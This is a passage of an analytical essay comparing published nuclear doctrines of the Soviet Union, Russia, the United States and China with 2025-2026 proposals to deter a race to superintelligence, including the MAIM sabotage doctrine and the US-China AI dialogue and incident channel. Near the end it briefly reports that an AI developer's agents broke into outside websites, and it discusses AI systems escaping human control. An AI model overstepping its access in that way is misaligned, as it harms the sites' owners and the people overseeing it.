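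The doctrine failed if Soviet planners came to think that the Americans would not fire even a few nuclear weapons, and the interviews give mixed evidence on whether they did. Batenin said, "We expected NATO to launch nuclear strikes at some point." But Danilevich recalled that the General Staff thought NATO had grown more cautious. By the late 1970s it saw a chance of a long conventional phase in a European war, and by the early 1980s of a war without any nuclear weapons. Schlesinger believed that his options had reduced Soviet hopes of avoiding American first use, but those hopes seem to have grown in the decade after he announced the options.

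His defenders can reply that the officers might have been even more confident without the limited options, since they attributed their confidence to new Soviet weapons, above all the SS-20 missile, and to the Soviet bloc's larger armies. The General Staff also hoped to avoid nuclear war in Europe, so it plainly still feared one.

In NSDM-242, Nixon wanted limited strikes to end a war early, at the lowest possible level of violence. But a Soviet command that did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited might have answered ten warheads with hundreds. The disbelief that helped to prevent a war would then have made the doctrine useless or even harmful once one had begun.

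### Missile factories and Marshall's doubts

Hines concluded that American "policy pronouncements" had little effect on Soviet decisions about how many missiles to build. Missile industry leaders wanted steady production and usually got it. Kataev remembered a factory director asking Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them. The director replied, "how will we feed the workers?" and Ustinov took them.

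In July 1969 Brezhnev's Defence Council met near Yalta to choose between two new missiles. The argument was partly about doctrine, because the missile with more warheads suited a country that hoped to strike early, and the better-protected one suited a country that meant to retaliate. The council endorsed retaliation but ordered both, to avoid disappointing either missile's supporters. The missiles were almost certainly the SS-19 and the SS-17, two of the types whose testing alarmed Schlesinger in 1973. Grechko avoided the official collecting signatures before he signed the decision, and then delayed the work on protecting silos for years.

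By the time Schlesinger warned about Soviet missiles, the Soviet government had therefore already chosen two of them through an internal compromise. American technology influenced the Soviets more than American statements did. Nearly all the Soviet sources said that their designers had copied American advances such as multiple warheads.

Marshall was not convinced that the industrialists had mattered so much. According to Burr and Savranskaya, he wrote in a covering memorandum of September 1995 that he was not entirely satisfied with the report and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. His doubts are relevant to the claim that American doctrine had little effect on the Soviet build-up, because if the generals had more say than Hines thought, they may have ordered some of the missiles in response to American plans. His doubts do not concern what the officers said about first strikes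 or limited war.

### Memory, motive and other records

Hines acknowledged that memory can be selective, defensive or self-promoting. The interviewees spoke after their country had lost the Cold War, some after it had ceased to exist, and they had reasons to present themselves as cautious and others as reckless. Officers blamed the industrialists for the build-up, and several people blamed Grechko, who had died in 1976, for the interest in striking first. A retired general would also have found it easier to say he had feared an American attack than to say he had hoped to gain from a Soviet one.

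Batenin's account of Ogarkov needs particular care because Batenin worked for Akhromeev, Ogarkov's subordinate, whom Ustinov had treated from about 1982 as the real head of the General Staff while ignoring Ogarkov. His account of Ogarkov's reasoning is still believable because it does Ogarkov credit.

The witnesses were not fully independent of one another. Kataev and Surikov helped to arrange interviews and advised Hines on how Soviet decisions had worked, and their institute in Moscow conducted some of the interviews in 1993. Hines also began with a published view. He and a colleague had argued in a 1983 article that NATO analysts were projecting their own plans on to the Soviet Union, and his interviews largely supported that view.

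The witnesses also contradicted one another. Kataev and General Varfolomei Korobushin said the Soviet Union had installed a system called Dead Hand, which could launch missiles automatically after a strike killed the leadership. Danilevich said the military had rejected the idea, as did Surikov, who said he had helped design the system. Since informed witnesses disagreed about whether a weapon existed, their memories of what they had thought about an American policy deserve even less trust.

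Other records support the main points. An Afghan colonel who studied at the Soviet General Staff academy between 1973 and 1975 copied out its lectures and later gave them to the American government. The lecturers showed little confidence in winning a nuclear war and warned that limited nuclear use would not last long. They were teaching officers at the time, so their views did not come from hindsight.

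The German Defence Ministry concluded from East German papers that the Soviet bloc had practised using nuclear weapons first. The historian Beatrice Heuser read the same material and found that the exercises always assumed NATO was already preparing to fire, so the strikes were pre-emptive. Batenin described the same plan to Hines and colleagues. He said Soviet officers listened to NATO's hourly test signal and believed they would recognise an order to release nuclear weapons. The 1982 Soviet pledge did not mention this exception for pre-emptive strikes, which mattered because a misread signal could have made the Soviet Union the first to fire.

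Burr and Savranskaya also cite a 1994 conference of American and Russian policymakers and a 2006 meeting of retired officers in Stockholm. Participants confirmed that Soviet military models assumed NATO would strike first. But Tsygichko attended the Stockholm meeting, so it partly repeats the same evidence. Prompted by Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, the two editors wrote that they would still like to ask the Soviet officials whether they had ever considered how the Soviet posture looked from Washington.

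Hines repeatedly tried and failed to get access to post-1960 records in the Defence Ministry and Central Committee archives, so he had no Soviet staff paper on Schlesinger's announcement or PD-59 to compare with what the officers remembered.

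## Since 1991: published nuclear doctrine in the United States, Russia and China

Analysts cannot yet ask retired officers how they interpreted the doctrines now in force, as Hines did with Soviet officers about American doctrine, so they have to judge the effect of these doctrines from what governments say and do in public. They have more to read than analysts did during the Cold War. Russia abandoned Brezhnev's 1982 no-first-use pledge in 1993 and now publishes the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. The United States publishes a summary of its employment guidance, and China has repeated the same short no-first-use pledge since 1964.

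### Russia's principles of 2020 and 2024

Vladimir Putin signed the first version of Russia's principles of nuclear deterrence on 2 June 2020. According to *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020), Russia had never before set out its nuclear deterrence policy in one public document. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, found that it contained little new and mostly clarified points that earlier military doctrines had left vague. Putin signed a replacement on 19 November 2024.

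The table compares the two. The 2020 wording is from *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), a translation by CNA, an American research organisation. The 2024 wording is from the Russian foreign ministry's English version, which appears in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2025).

| Subject | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
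| Role of nuclear weapons | "Exclusively" a means of deterrence | A means of deterrence |
| Whom Russia deters | Hostile states and alliances with weapons of mass destruction or strong conventional forces | Also states that lend territory, airspace, waters or resources for aggression |
| Attack by one member of an alliance | No clause | Counts as an attack by the whole alliance |
| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | No clause | Counts as a joint attack |
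| Conventional attack that could lead to nuclear use | One that puts "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy | One that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies | Could lead to nuclear use | Same |
| Enemy action of any kind that could disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation | Could lead to nuclear use | Same |
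| Massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the border | No clause | Could lead to nuclear use |
| Nuclear, chemical or biological attack on Russian forces abroad | No clause | Could lead to nuclear use |
| Listed military dangers | Six | Ten, including new or larger alliances, big exercises near the border and the isolation of part of Russia |
| Arms control | Compliance is the first principle of deterrence | No such principle |
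| Size of the nuclear force | "Minimally sufficient" | "Sufficient" |

The most important change concerns conventional attacks. Under the 2020 text, Russia could respond to one with nuclear weapons only if the attack endangered the existence of the state or could disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. The new text keeps the second condition but loosens the first, so the loss of a province might now be enough. The revision made official a threat Putin had voiced in September 2022, when he warned that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territorial integrity.

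Both versions only list conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons and leave the decision to the president. According to PBS's *Putin formally lowers threshold for using nuclear weapons*, the broad wording avoids a firm commitment and keeps Putin's options open. A Western official therefore could not tell from the text alone what Russia would do.

Translation adds some confusion, as it did with American speeches in the Cold War. In *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), translated by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College, Russia reserves the right to "deploy" nuclear weapons in reply to an attack. The Russian verb, *primenit*, means "use", and the Russian foreign ministry's English translation says "employ". The institute's translation also refers to an enemy "strike" on sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation,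 while the ministry's refers to "actions" affecting them. A cyberattack on a command centre clearly fits the ministry's wording but might not fit the institute's.

The published text also does not include instructions for officers on how to fight. Johnson, in *Russia’s Deceptive Nuclear Policy*, assumes that Russia has secret guidance for using its weapons and thinks it "defies belief" that any government would publish it. Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*, cites leaked Russian files from 2008 to 2014 that officers had prepared for war games and naval presentations. The files suggested a fairly low threshold for using small nuclear weapons. For most of those years, Russia's public doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the state's existence was at stake.

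### Long-range missiles for Ukraine

The revision grew out of a dispute over whether Ukraine could fire Western missiles into Russia. Ukraine had American ATACMS missiles, with a range of 300 kilometres, and British Storm Shadow missiles, with a range of 250, but the United States and Britain allowed their use only against targets inside Ukraine. In June 2024, as Ukraine pressed for permission to strike deeper, Putin said Russia was considering changes to its doctrine. On 12 September he warned that allowing such strikes would mean NATO countries were "at war with Russia", and on 25 September he described the planned changes.

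*ATACMS, Storm Shadow and Nuclear Risk*, an analysis from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, dates the events that followed. On 17 November the press reported that Washington had given permission. On 19 November Putin signed the new text and Ukraine fired ATACMS missiles at an ammunition depot in Bryansk, inside Russia. Ukraine used Storm Shadows inside Russia the next day. On 21 November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could carry nuclear warheads but was armed with conventional ones.

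Starchak (2024), in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?*, thinks Putin would probably never have issued the new doctrine without the American decision. That may explain when he signed it, but he had described its contents eight weeks earlier, in September. The revision could still have worked as a warning then, and Washington still went ahead with its decision.

### The case that the threats failed

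Russia had already failed to act on similar threats. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, notes that Russia had not used nuclear weapons in response to attacks on occupied land it claims as its own, drone strikes deep inside Russia, or Ukraine's seizure of part of the Kursk region in August 2024. Ukrainian troops still held Russian territory when Putin signed the doctrine, which addresses threats to territorial integrity. Starchak argues that the lower Russia sets the threshold for nuclear use, the harder it is to convince anyone that a threshold exists, and that the vague phrase "critical threat" invites enemies to test how much territory they can take.

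CISAC argues that it is believable Russia would use nuclear weapons to save the state, but that Ukraine wanted to drive Russian forces out and had no plan to destroy or occupy Russia. Putin could lose the war and keep all of Russia's territory, so by using nuclear weapons he would risk the country's devastation to avoid a defeat it could survive.

### The case that they slowed Western aid

The other reading is based on weapons that arrived late or never. In March 2022 Poland and the United States agreed not to send Ukraine Polish MiG-29 fighters. ECFR, a European think tank, counts this as a success for Russian nuclear threats in *Shadow of the bomb*. In May 2022 Biden said he would not send rockets that could reach into Russia. Allison reports that American officials asked whether Ukraine needed each weapon, whether it could use it, whether the United States had it to give, and how Russia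 would respond. When Russia did nothing after one delivery, they considered the next. He thinks this caution was excessive from early 2023 and harmed Ukraine.

Others think the effect of Russia's nuclear threats wore off. SCEEUS's *Fear and Laughter at Russia’s Attempts at Nuclear Blackmail in Ukraine* (2024), from a Swedish research centre, found that the threats at first stopped or delayed aid from some major powers but became less effective over time. IAI, an Italian institute, distinguishes the threat meant to keep NATO out of the war from the threat meant to stop deliveries of long-range arms. NATO has stayed out, but the second threat gradually lost its effect, and in May 2025 Ukraine's allies revealed that they had lifted all remaining range limits.

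The two readings are compatible, because the same official can disbelieve the threat, delay sending a missile for months because of it, and later send the missile anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official in Washington starts with a one-in-ten belief that Putin is the kind of leader who would answer a serious Ukrainian attack on Russian-claimed territory with nuclear weapons half the time. After three such attacks and no nuclear reply, that belief should fall to about 1.4%, and the chance of a nuclear reply to the next attack to about 0.7%, so the threat has largely failed. But if sending a missile is worth 1 to the West and nuclear war is worth −1,000, any chance above about 0.1% is a reason to wait, and 0.7% is well above that limit. If Ukraine's position worsens and the missile becomes worth 10, the limit rises to about 1%, and the West sends it.

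Thousands of North Korean soldiers joined Russia's war in late 2024, and Allison treats their arrival as the turning point in the American decision on long-range strikes. He cautions that nobody can prove causation without records of the decisions. Doubts about training and stocks, as well as Russian threats, could delay a weapon, and the same threats had different effects in different capitals. Britain supplied Storm Shadows in May 2023, while Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, kept refusing to send the comparable Taurus missile.

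Even counting nuclear threats is difficult. The Nautilus Institute's *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty-first century* questions one tally of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, said in 2024 that nobody could rule out a nuclear war starting by accident, which listeners could take as a threat or as a fair warning.

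Russia's published doctrine was probably not what slowed Western aid to Ukraine in 2022 and 2023. The version then in force allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack put the state's existence in jeopardy or could disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation, and delivering fighter jets to Ukraine was far from meeting either condition. The text may even have reassured careful readers. In June 2024 the Russian analyst Sergei Karaganov publicly urged Putin to climb the ladder of nuclear escalation faster, and Putin replied that none of the exceptional cases in the doctrine had arisen. Western governments also watched Russia's warheads, and Allison finds no sign that Russia prepared them for use. Moscow notified Washington through a nuclear risk reduction channel before it fired the Oreshnik missile.

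### American ambiguity and the "sole purpose" dispute

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It follows a policy of deliberate ambiguity, leaving unclear which attacks would bring a nuclear reply, so that an enemy has to allow for one in more situations than the government would want to list. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a typical example, described deterring nuclear attack as the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons but left open their use in a narrow range of other cases involving attacks with strategic effects. It also promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

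Reformers want to replace "fundamental role" with "sole purpose", meaning that the weapons exist only to deter a nuclear attack or respond to one. This is close to a no-first-use pledge, but it describes why a government has the weapons rather than what it will do with them. A president could argue that firing first at missiles about to launch served that purpose. Barack Obama's 2010 review made sole purpose a goal for later. Biden endorsed it as a candidate, but his review rejected both sole purpose and no first use because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

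In a 2009 essay for Arms Control Wonk, Pollack noticed that opponents of a no-first-use pledge made two seemingly conflicting objections: some thought it too weak to mean anything, and others thought it would constrain the president in an emergency. Both could be right if the pledge restrained the government that made it but failed to convince the enemy, which would be the worst result from a hawk's point of view. Reformers can reply that an American president has little use for a first strike anyway, given the strength of American conventional forces.

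By contrast, the 2018 review by Donald Trump's first administration appeared to extend the nuclear threat to cover a crippling cyberattack, according to the historian Francis Gavin's War on the Rocks essay *Must We Mean What We Say?*. Gavin cites James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, who asked whether such a threat was credible and whether Russia or China might copy it. Russia did add non-nuclear conditions for nuclear use in 2024, though the war in Ukraine explains that better than imitation does.

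Ambiguity can also come from combining public and private messages. After Putin's threats in September 2022, American officials spoke publicly of "catastrophic" consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon, without saying what they would be. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, later claimed that the Americans had privately told the Russians that the United States would destroy all Russian positions in Ukraine with conventional weapons. If he was right, the threat was vague only in public. Allison notes that the threat may also have been a bluff.

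Gavin doubts that anyone can measure what posture reviews achieve, because deterrence and reassurance depend on credibility and resolve, which he thinks are almost impossible to observe. Even the people who write American national security strategies rarely agree afterwards about what the documents were for.

### The employment report of November 2024

American law requires the defence secretary to report to Congress when the president issues new guidance on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon published such a report on 15 November 2024, four days before Putin signed his decree on Russia's nuclear doctrine. Nixon's and Carter's orders on nuclear use were secret, and the public learned of them through selective announcements and leaks. The government now officially publishes a summary of part of its employment policy.

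According to the report, which the National Institute for Public Policy reprints, Biden had directed that:

- the United States must be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time;
- planners must use non-nuclear weapons to support nuclear missions where they can;
- every plan for answering a limited nuclear attack must include a way of managing escalation;
- American forces must threaten what an enemy values most and keep the ability to destroy nuclear weapons, without relying on threats to cities.

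Much of this resembled the doctrine of Schlesinger and Brown. Biden's guidance, like Nixon's, was to end a war with the least possible damage and on the best terms available. The public statement also came before the war plans were updated, as it had in 1974. The Pentagon wrote that it had not yet turned the guidance into military instructions and updated plans.

A Russian or Chinese officer could learn the priorities from the report, but not the targets, the number of weapons or the size of the smallest option. The statement about counterforce is believable because it is unwelcome to many readers and matches decades of American practice. Other statements are less credible. The Pentagon repeated that day to day it aims its missiles at the open ocean rather than at any country, but no foreign government can check this, and crews can change the targets within minutes.

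In Trump's second term, improvised statements have drawn more attention than written doctrine. When Medvedev made new threats in the summer of 2025, Trump said he had ordered two "nuclear submarines" to appropriate regions, without saying whether he meant nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered ones. That October he announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons, and officials then had to explain whether he meant explosive tests. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, so there is no longer an agreed limit to compare with either country's statements.

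### China's pledge and its new silos

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time under any circumstances", and never to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear states. It has also promoted a treaty that would bind other nuclear powers to the same rule. For decades the small size of its arsenal made the pledge easy to believe. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated the Chinese stockpile at a little over 200 warheads, far too few to disarm the United States, so a Chinese first strike would have achieved little and brought devastating retaliation. Chinese leaders had long believed that they could deter an attack if they were able to do even limited damage in response.

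That supporting evidence is weakening. In its December 2024 report on China, as excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and forecast over 1,000 by 2030. It also counted 320 new missile silos in three fields and expected China to more than double its silos for an older type of missile, to about 50. It judged that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if conventional attacks threatened its nuclear forces or command system, or if defeat over Taiwan endangered Communist Party rule.

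The silos are harder to interpret than the total. Attacking all 370 with two warheads each would use 740, nearly half of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States. A government that meant only to retaliate could want silos for that reason. It could also plan to launch the missiles once it detected an incoming attack. The Pentagon thinks China is working towards this, and it connects the silos with launching on warning rather than with a surprise attack. Soviet generals once took lightly protected American silos as proof of a planned first strike, and they were mostly wrong. The same mistake is possible with Chinese silos.

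China seems to regard launch on warning as consistent with its no-first-use pledge, since the enemy would have fired first. But if China launched on a false alarm, it would break the pledge while believing it had kept it. Chinese military writers acknowledge that warning systems can cause a nuclear war by accident.

The DF-26 missile raises a similar difficulty. It is precise and can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the Pentagon considers it the system most likely to carry a future small nuclear weapon. Such a weapon would suit a limited first strike in a war over Taiwan, or a proportionate reply if the United States used small nuclear weapons against a Chinese invasion fleet, a possibility that began to worry Chinese commentators in 2018. Because some nuclear and conventional missile units operate together, American attacks on the conventional units could damage the nuclear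 force by mistake. Chinese leaders would then have to decide whether the pledge still applied, and the Pentagon calls their likely answer "a key unknown".

The Pentagon has reason to emphasise the threat, since it asks Congress for money to meet it, and it qualifies most of these judgments with "probably". But China has done little to make its pledge easier to believe. It has not publicly explained its build-up, and after one round of arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 it refused to hold another. In September 2025 it paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles through Beijing, and in November it repeated the pledge in a government white paper.

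## 2025 and 2026: published proposals to deter a race to superintelligence

Unlike the nuclear doctrines now in force, which governments issued, the best-known doctrine for deterring a race to superintelligence was written by three private citizens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project to deter the rival from trying to dominate the world through AI. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and called an attack on a rival's AI project "maiming" it. By the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly adopted this doctrine or anything like it.

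### The authors and their readers

None of the three held government office when they published the paper in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a national commission on AI and security that advised Congress and the president until 2021. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepared training data for AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. He moved to Meta later in 2025 and was its chief AI officer in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Meta is openly trying to build superintelligence, and the paper had warned that such a bid would invite sabotage.

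The paper addresses "states" in general, but most of its practical advice is for Washington, such as making AI chips at home and easing visas for foreign AI scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue against three positions in the American debate: leaving AI developers alone, halting development voluntarily, and running a government crash programme to win a monopoly. The last had some official support, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in November 2024. The commission wrote of AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe its goal as superintelligence and a strategic monopoly.

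Their main objection is that China "would not sit idle" while the United States built such a thing. Dulles, McNamara and Brown described what their own government would do. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly predict what other governments would do, and their clearest example is a Chinese response that Beijing has never threatened.

### Why they expect sabotage

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research on AI and design their own successors. The paper's example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

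A government watching another state race to superintelligence would be in danger whether or not that state kept control of its AI. If the racing state lost control, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider "highly likely and the default" at full speed, everyone could die. If it kept control, it might gain weapons that cancelled other countries' nuclear deterrents, for example by locating submarines at sea or making missile defence work. Either way, the watching government would have a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the example also weakens their argument, because Washington left the programme alone and China tested a bomb in 1964.

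They also doubt that a racing state could protect its project. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Sabotage is a mild punishment by nuclear standards, so the threat has to be very believable. If, to use invented numbers, reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 to a government (*G*) and it would lose 10 in money and time if its project were sabotaged (*L*), then by the earlier rule it will give up only if it puts the chance of sabotage above *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 91%. If the sabotage could lead to a war that raised *L* to 1,000, the figure would fall to about 9%. This helps to explain why *Superintelligence Strategy* insists that a state seeking a monopoly "must assume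 competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". The threat of sabotage has one advantage over a nuclear threat, because carrying it out stops the project, while retaliating after a nuclear attack saves nobody's cities.

### What rivals would have to tell each other

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder. It starts with spying on a rival's project, continues through hidden interference, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and ends in wider hostilities, in which a state might threaten things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

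*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls on governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance. Each side's readiness to disable its rivals' AI projects "must be common knowledge", so that no one mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. Schlesinger hoped for something similar when he publicised limited nuclear options. The paper says that nuclear rivals once mapped each rung on the path to a launch, but that is true mainly of the Americans, since Moscow officially promised a full response to any nuclear attack.

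Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose a threshold. They list defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones without a clean solution. They reject AGI as a marker because people use the term in too many ways, and instead want policy to depend on three capabilities: advanced cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Only the last comes close to describing the recursion they fear, and a rival would have trouble telling from outside whether a company's research was fully autonomous or only mostly so.

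They suggest measuring this deterrent's strength by the number of critical undisclosed software flaws that a state could use against a major AI project. In 1961, Gilpatric could list American bombers and submarines without losing any of them. A government could announce how many flaws it knew about, but it could prove the number only by revealing the flaws, which the rival would then repair.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

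Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would need maintenance, as nuclear deterrence did. They propose that states:

- reach formal understandings not to fortify large data centres, as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences;
- improve their means of cyberattack, so that they need not use missiles;
- build large data centres far from cities;
- let rivals inspect AI projects, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, so that a state does not attack a data centre that merely serves consumers;
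- develop AI inspectors that could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied;
- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, which a threat might not deter;
- build joint off-switches.

Some of the nuclear parallels are weaker than they look. The authors treat the ABM Treaty as a deliberate choice by both superpowers to stay vulnerable, but cost, technology and American bargaining over Safeguard explain much of it. They also write that the superpowers put missile silos and command facilities far from large populations, but Strategic Air Command had its headquarters outside Omaha. Moving data centres away from cities might make the threat of an attack easier to believe, because an attack that killed few civilians would be easier to order. The authors do not discuss this possibility.

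Inspection may be the hardest nuclear arms control measure to copy for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Methods for looking inside a model are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

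Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that rivals who grow rich from ordinary AI will relax, then jointly supervise a slow recursion, in which AI develops better AI, and share the benefits.

### Description and recommendation in one text

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a condition, like mutual assured destruction, that can exist without any government adopting it. But they are inconsistent about whether it exists yet, and they also recommend policies.

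| Part of the paper | Wording | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "MAIM already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in" | The condition exists |
| Executive summary | "we are already approaching a dynamic similar to nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction" | It is near |
| Introduction | "a parallel form of deterrence could emerge" | It is possible |
| Answers to common questions | "a deterrence dynamic which may soon exist between major powers" | It may be near |
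| Chapter on deterrence | "AI powers must clarify the escalation ladder" | Recommendation |
| Chapter on deterrence | "states could improve their ability to maim destabilizing AI projects with cyberattacks" | Recommendation |
| Conclusion | "states can expand their arsenal of cyberattacks to disable threatening AI projects" | Recommendation |

The difference matters to a reader in Beijing. If the condition already exists, the paper only describes it, and "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". If it does not, the paper is proposing that governments create it.

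*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a list of questions and answers, and it answers "No" to whether it advocates attacking other countries' AI facilities. It compares its position to that of analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. That is fair, since the hope is that nobody will carry out the threat. But the paper also advises governments to acquire the means of sabotage and make their readiness known, which amounts to an acquisition policy and a declaratory policy.

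In the *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, director of the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls the paper "a call to action" and says policymakers "must put this strategy into action". Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory but write in their own names, cite the paper's deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. They define such arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit military AI. MAIM fits that definition poorly, because Hendrycks and colleagues say it can work without lengthy treaty negotiations. Fujimoto and Benz also observe that countries are still working out what they want from AI in security policy. That observation better reflects the paper's standing, since no government has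 endorsed it.

### American and Chinese declarations on AI

As of the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor China is known to have publicly named a level of AI development that a rival must not reach, or to have publicly threatened action against a rival's AI project that reaches it. Either government may have secret plans for sabotage, but these cannot deter a rival that does not know about them.

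American strategy documents focus on winning the AI race. The AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025 calls for faster development, more data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on chips for rivals. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 likewise sets the goal of American AI technology and standards leading the world. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also promised retaliation, but against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains".

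Washington acts openly against Chinese AI development through export controls. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. A deterrent threat is conditional, so a rival gains something by holding back. The chip rules apply whatever a Chinese laboratory plans to build, so they are not deterrence in the sense used for nuclear weapons.

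Chinese statements have been milder. Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2026 that AI must always stay under human control. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then called talks with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

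### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi's visit produced the first standing arrangement on AI risks between the two governments under Trump. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions, and China's has the same content but refers to AI throughout. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. An American official who mentions "SI" may therefore not mean machines that far exceed human abilities, and a foreign analyst searching official texts for a policy on superintelligence could be misled.

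Trump had limited the talks before they began, writing that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said they had held a first session, Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent suggested that later sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These topics are closer to the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* about terrorists than to the part about deterring rivals. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our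 two systems" and that he expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The incident channel comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues asked for, because it could keep one side from misreading an event in the other's computers. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents broke into outside websites. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other, after a similar accident, that no deliberate attack was under way. A phone line would help an innocent government explain itself quickly. But a government that had secretly sabotaged its rival would offer the same explanation, so a denial alone would prove little.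 An investor quoted in the same article wanted to know what counts as an "incident" and who would answer at each end, and the September texts answer neither question. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asks for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It does not mention the channel. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge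 of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

On the same trip, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement in its account of their meeting. The version Bessent described covers far more military decisions, but his account is the only public evidence of it.

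## What the gap between declared doctrine and war plans implies for AGI deterrence

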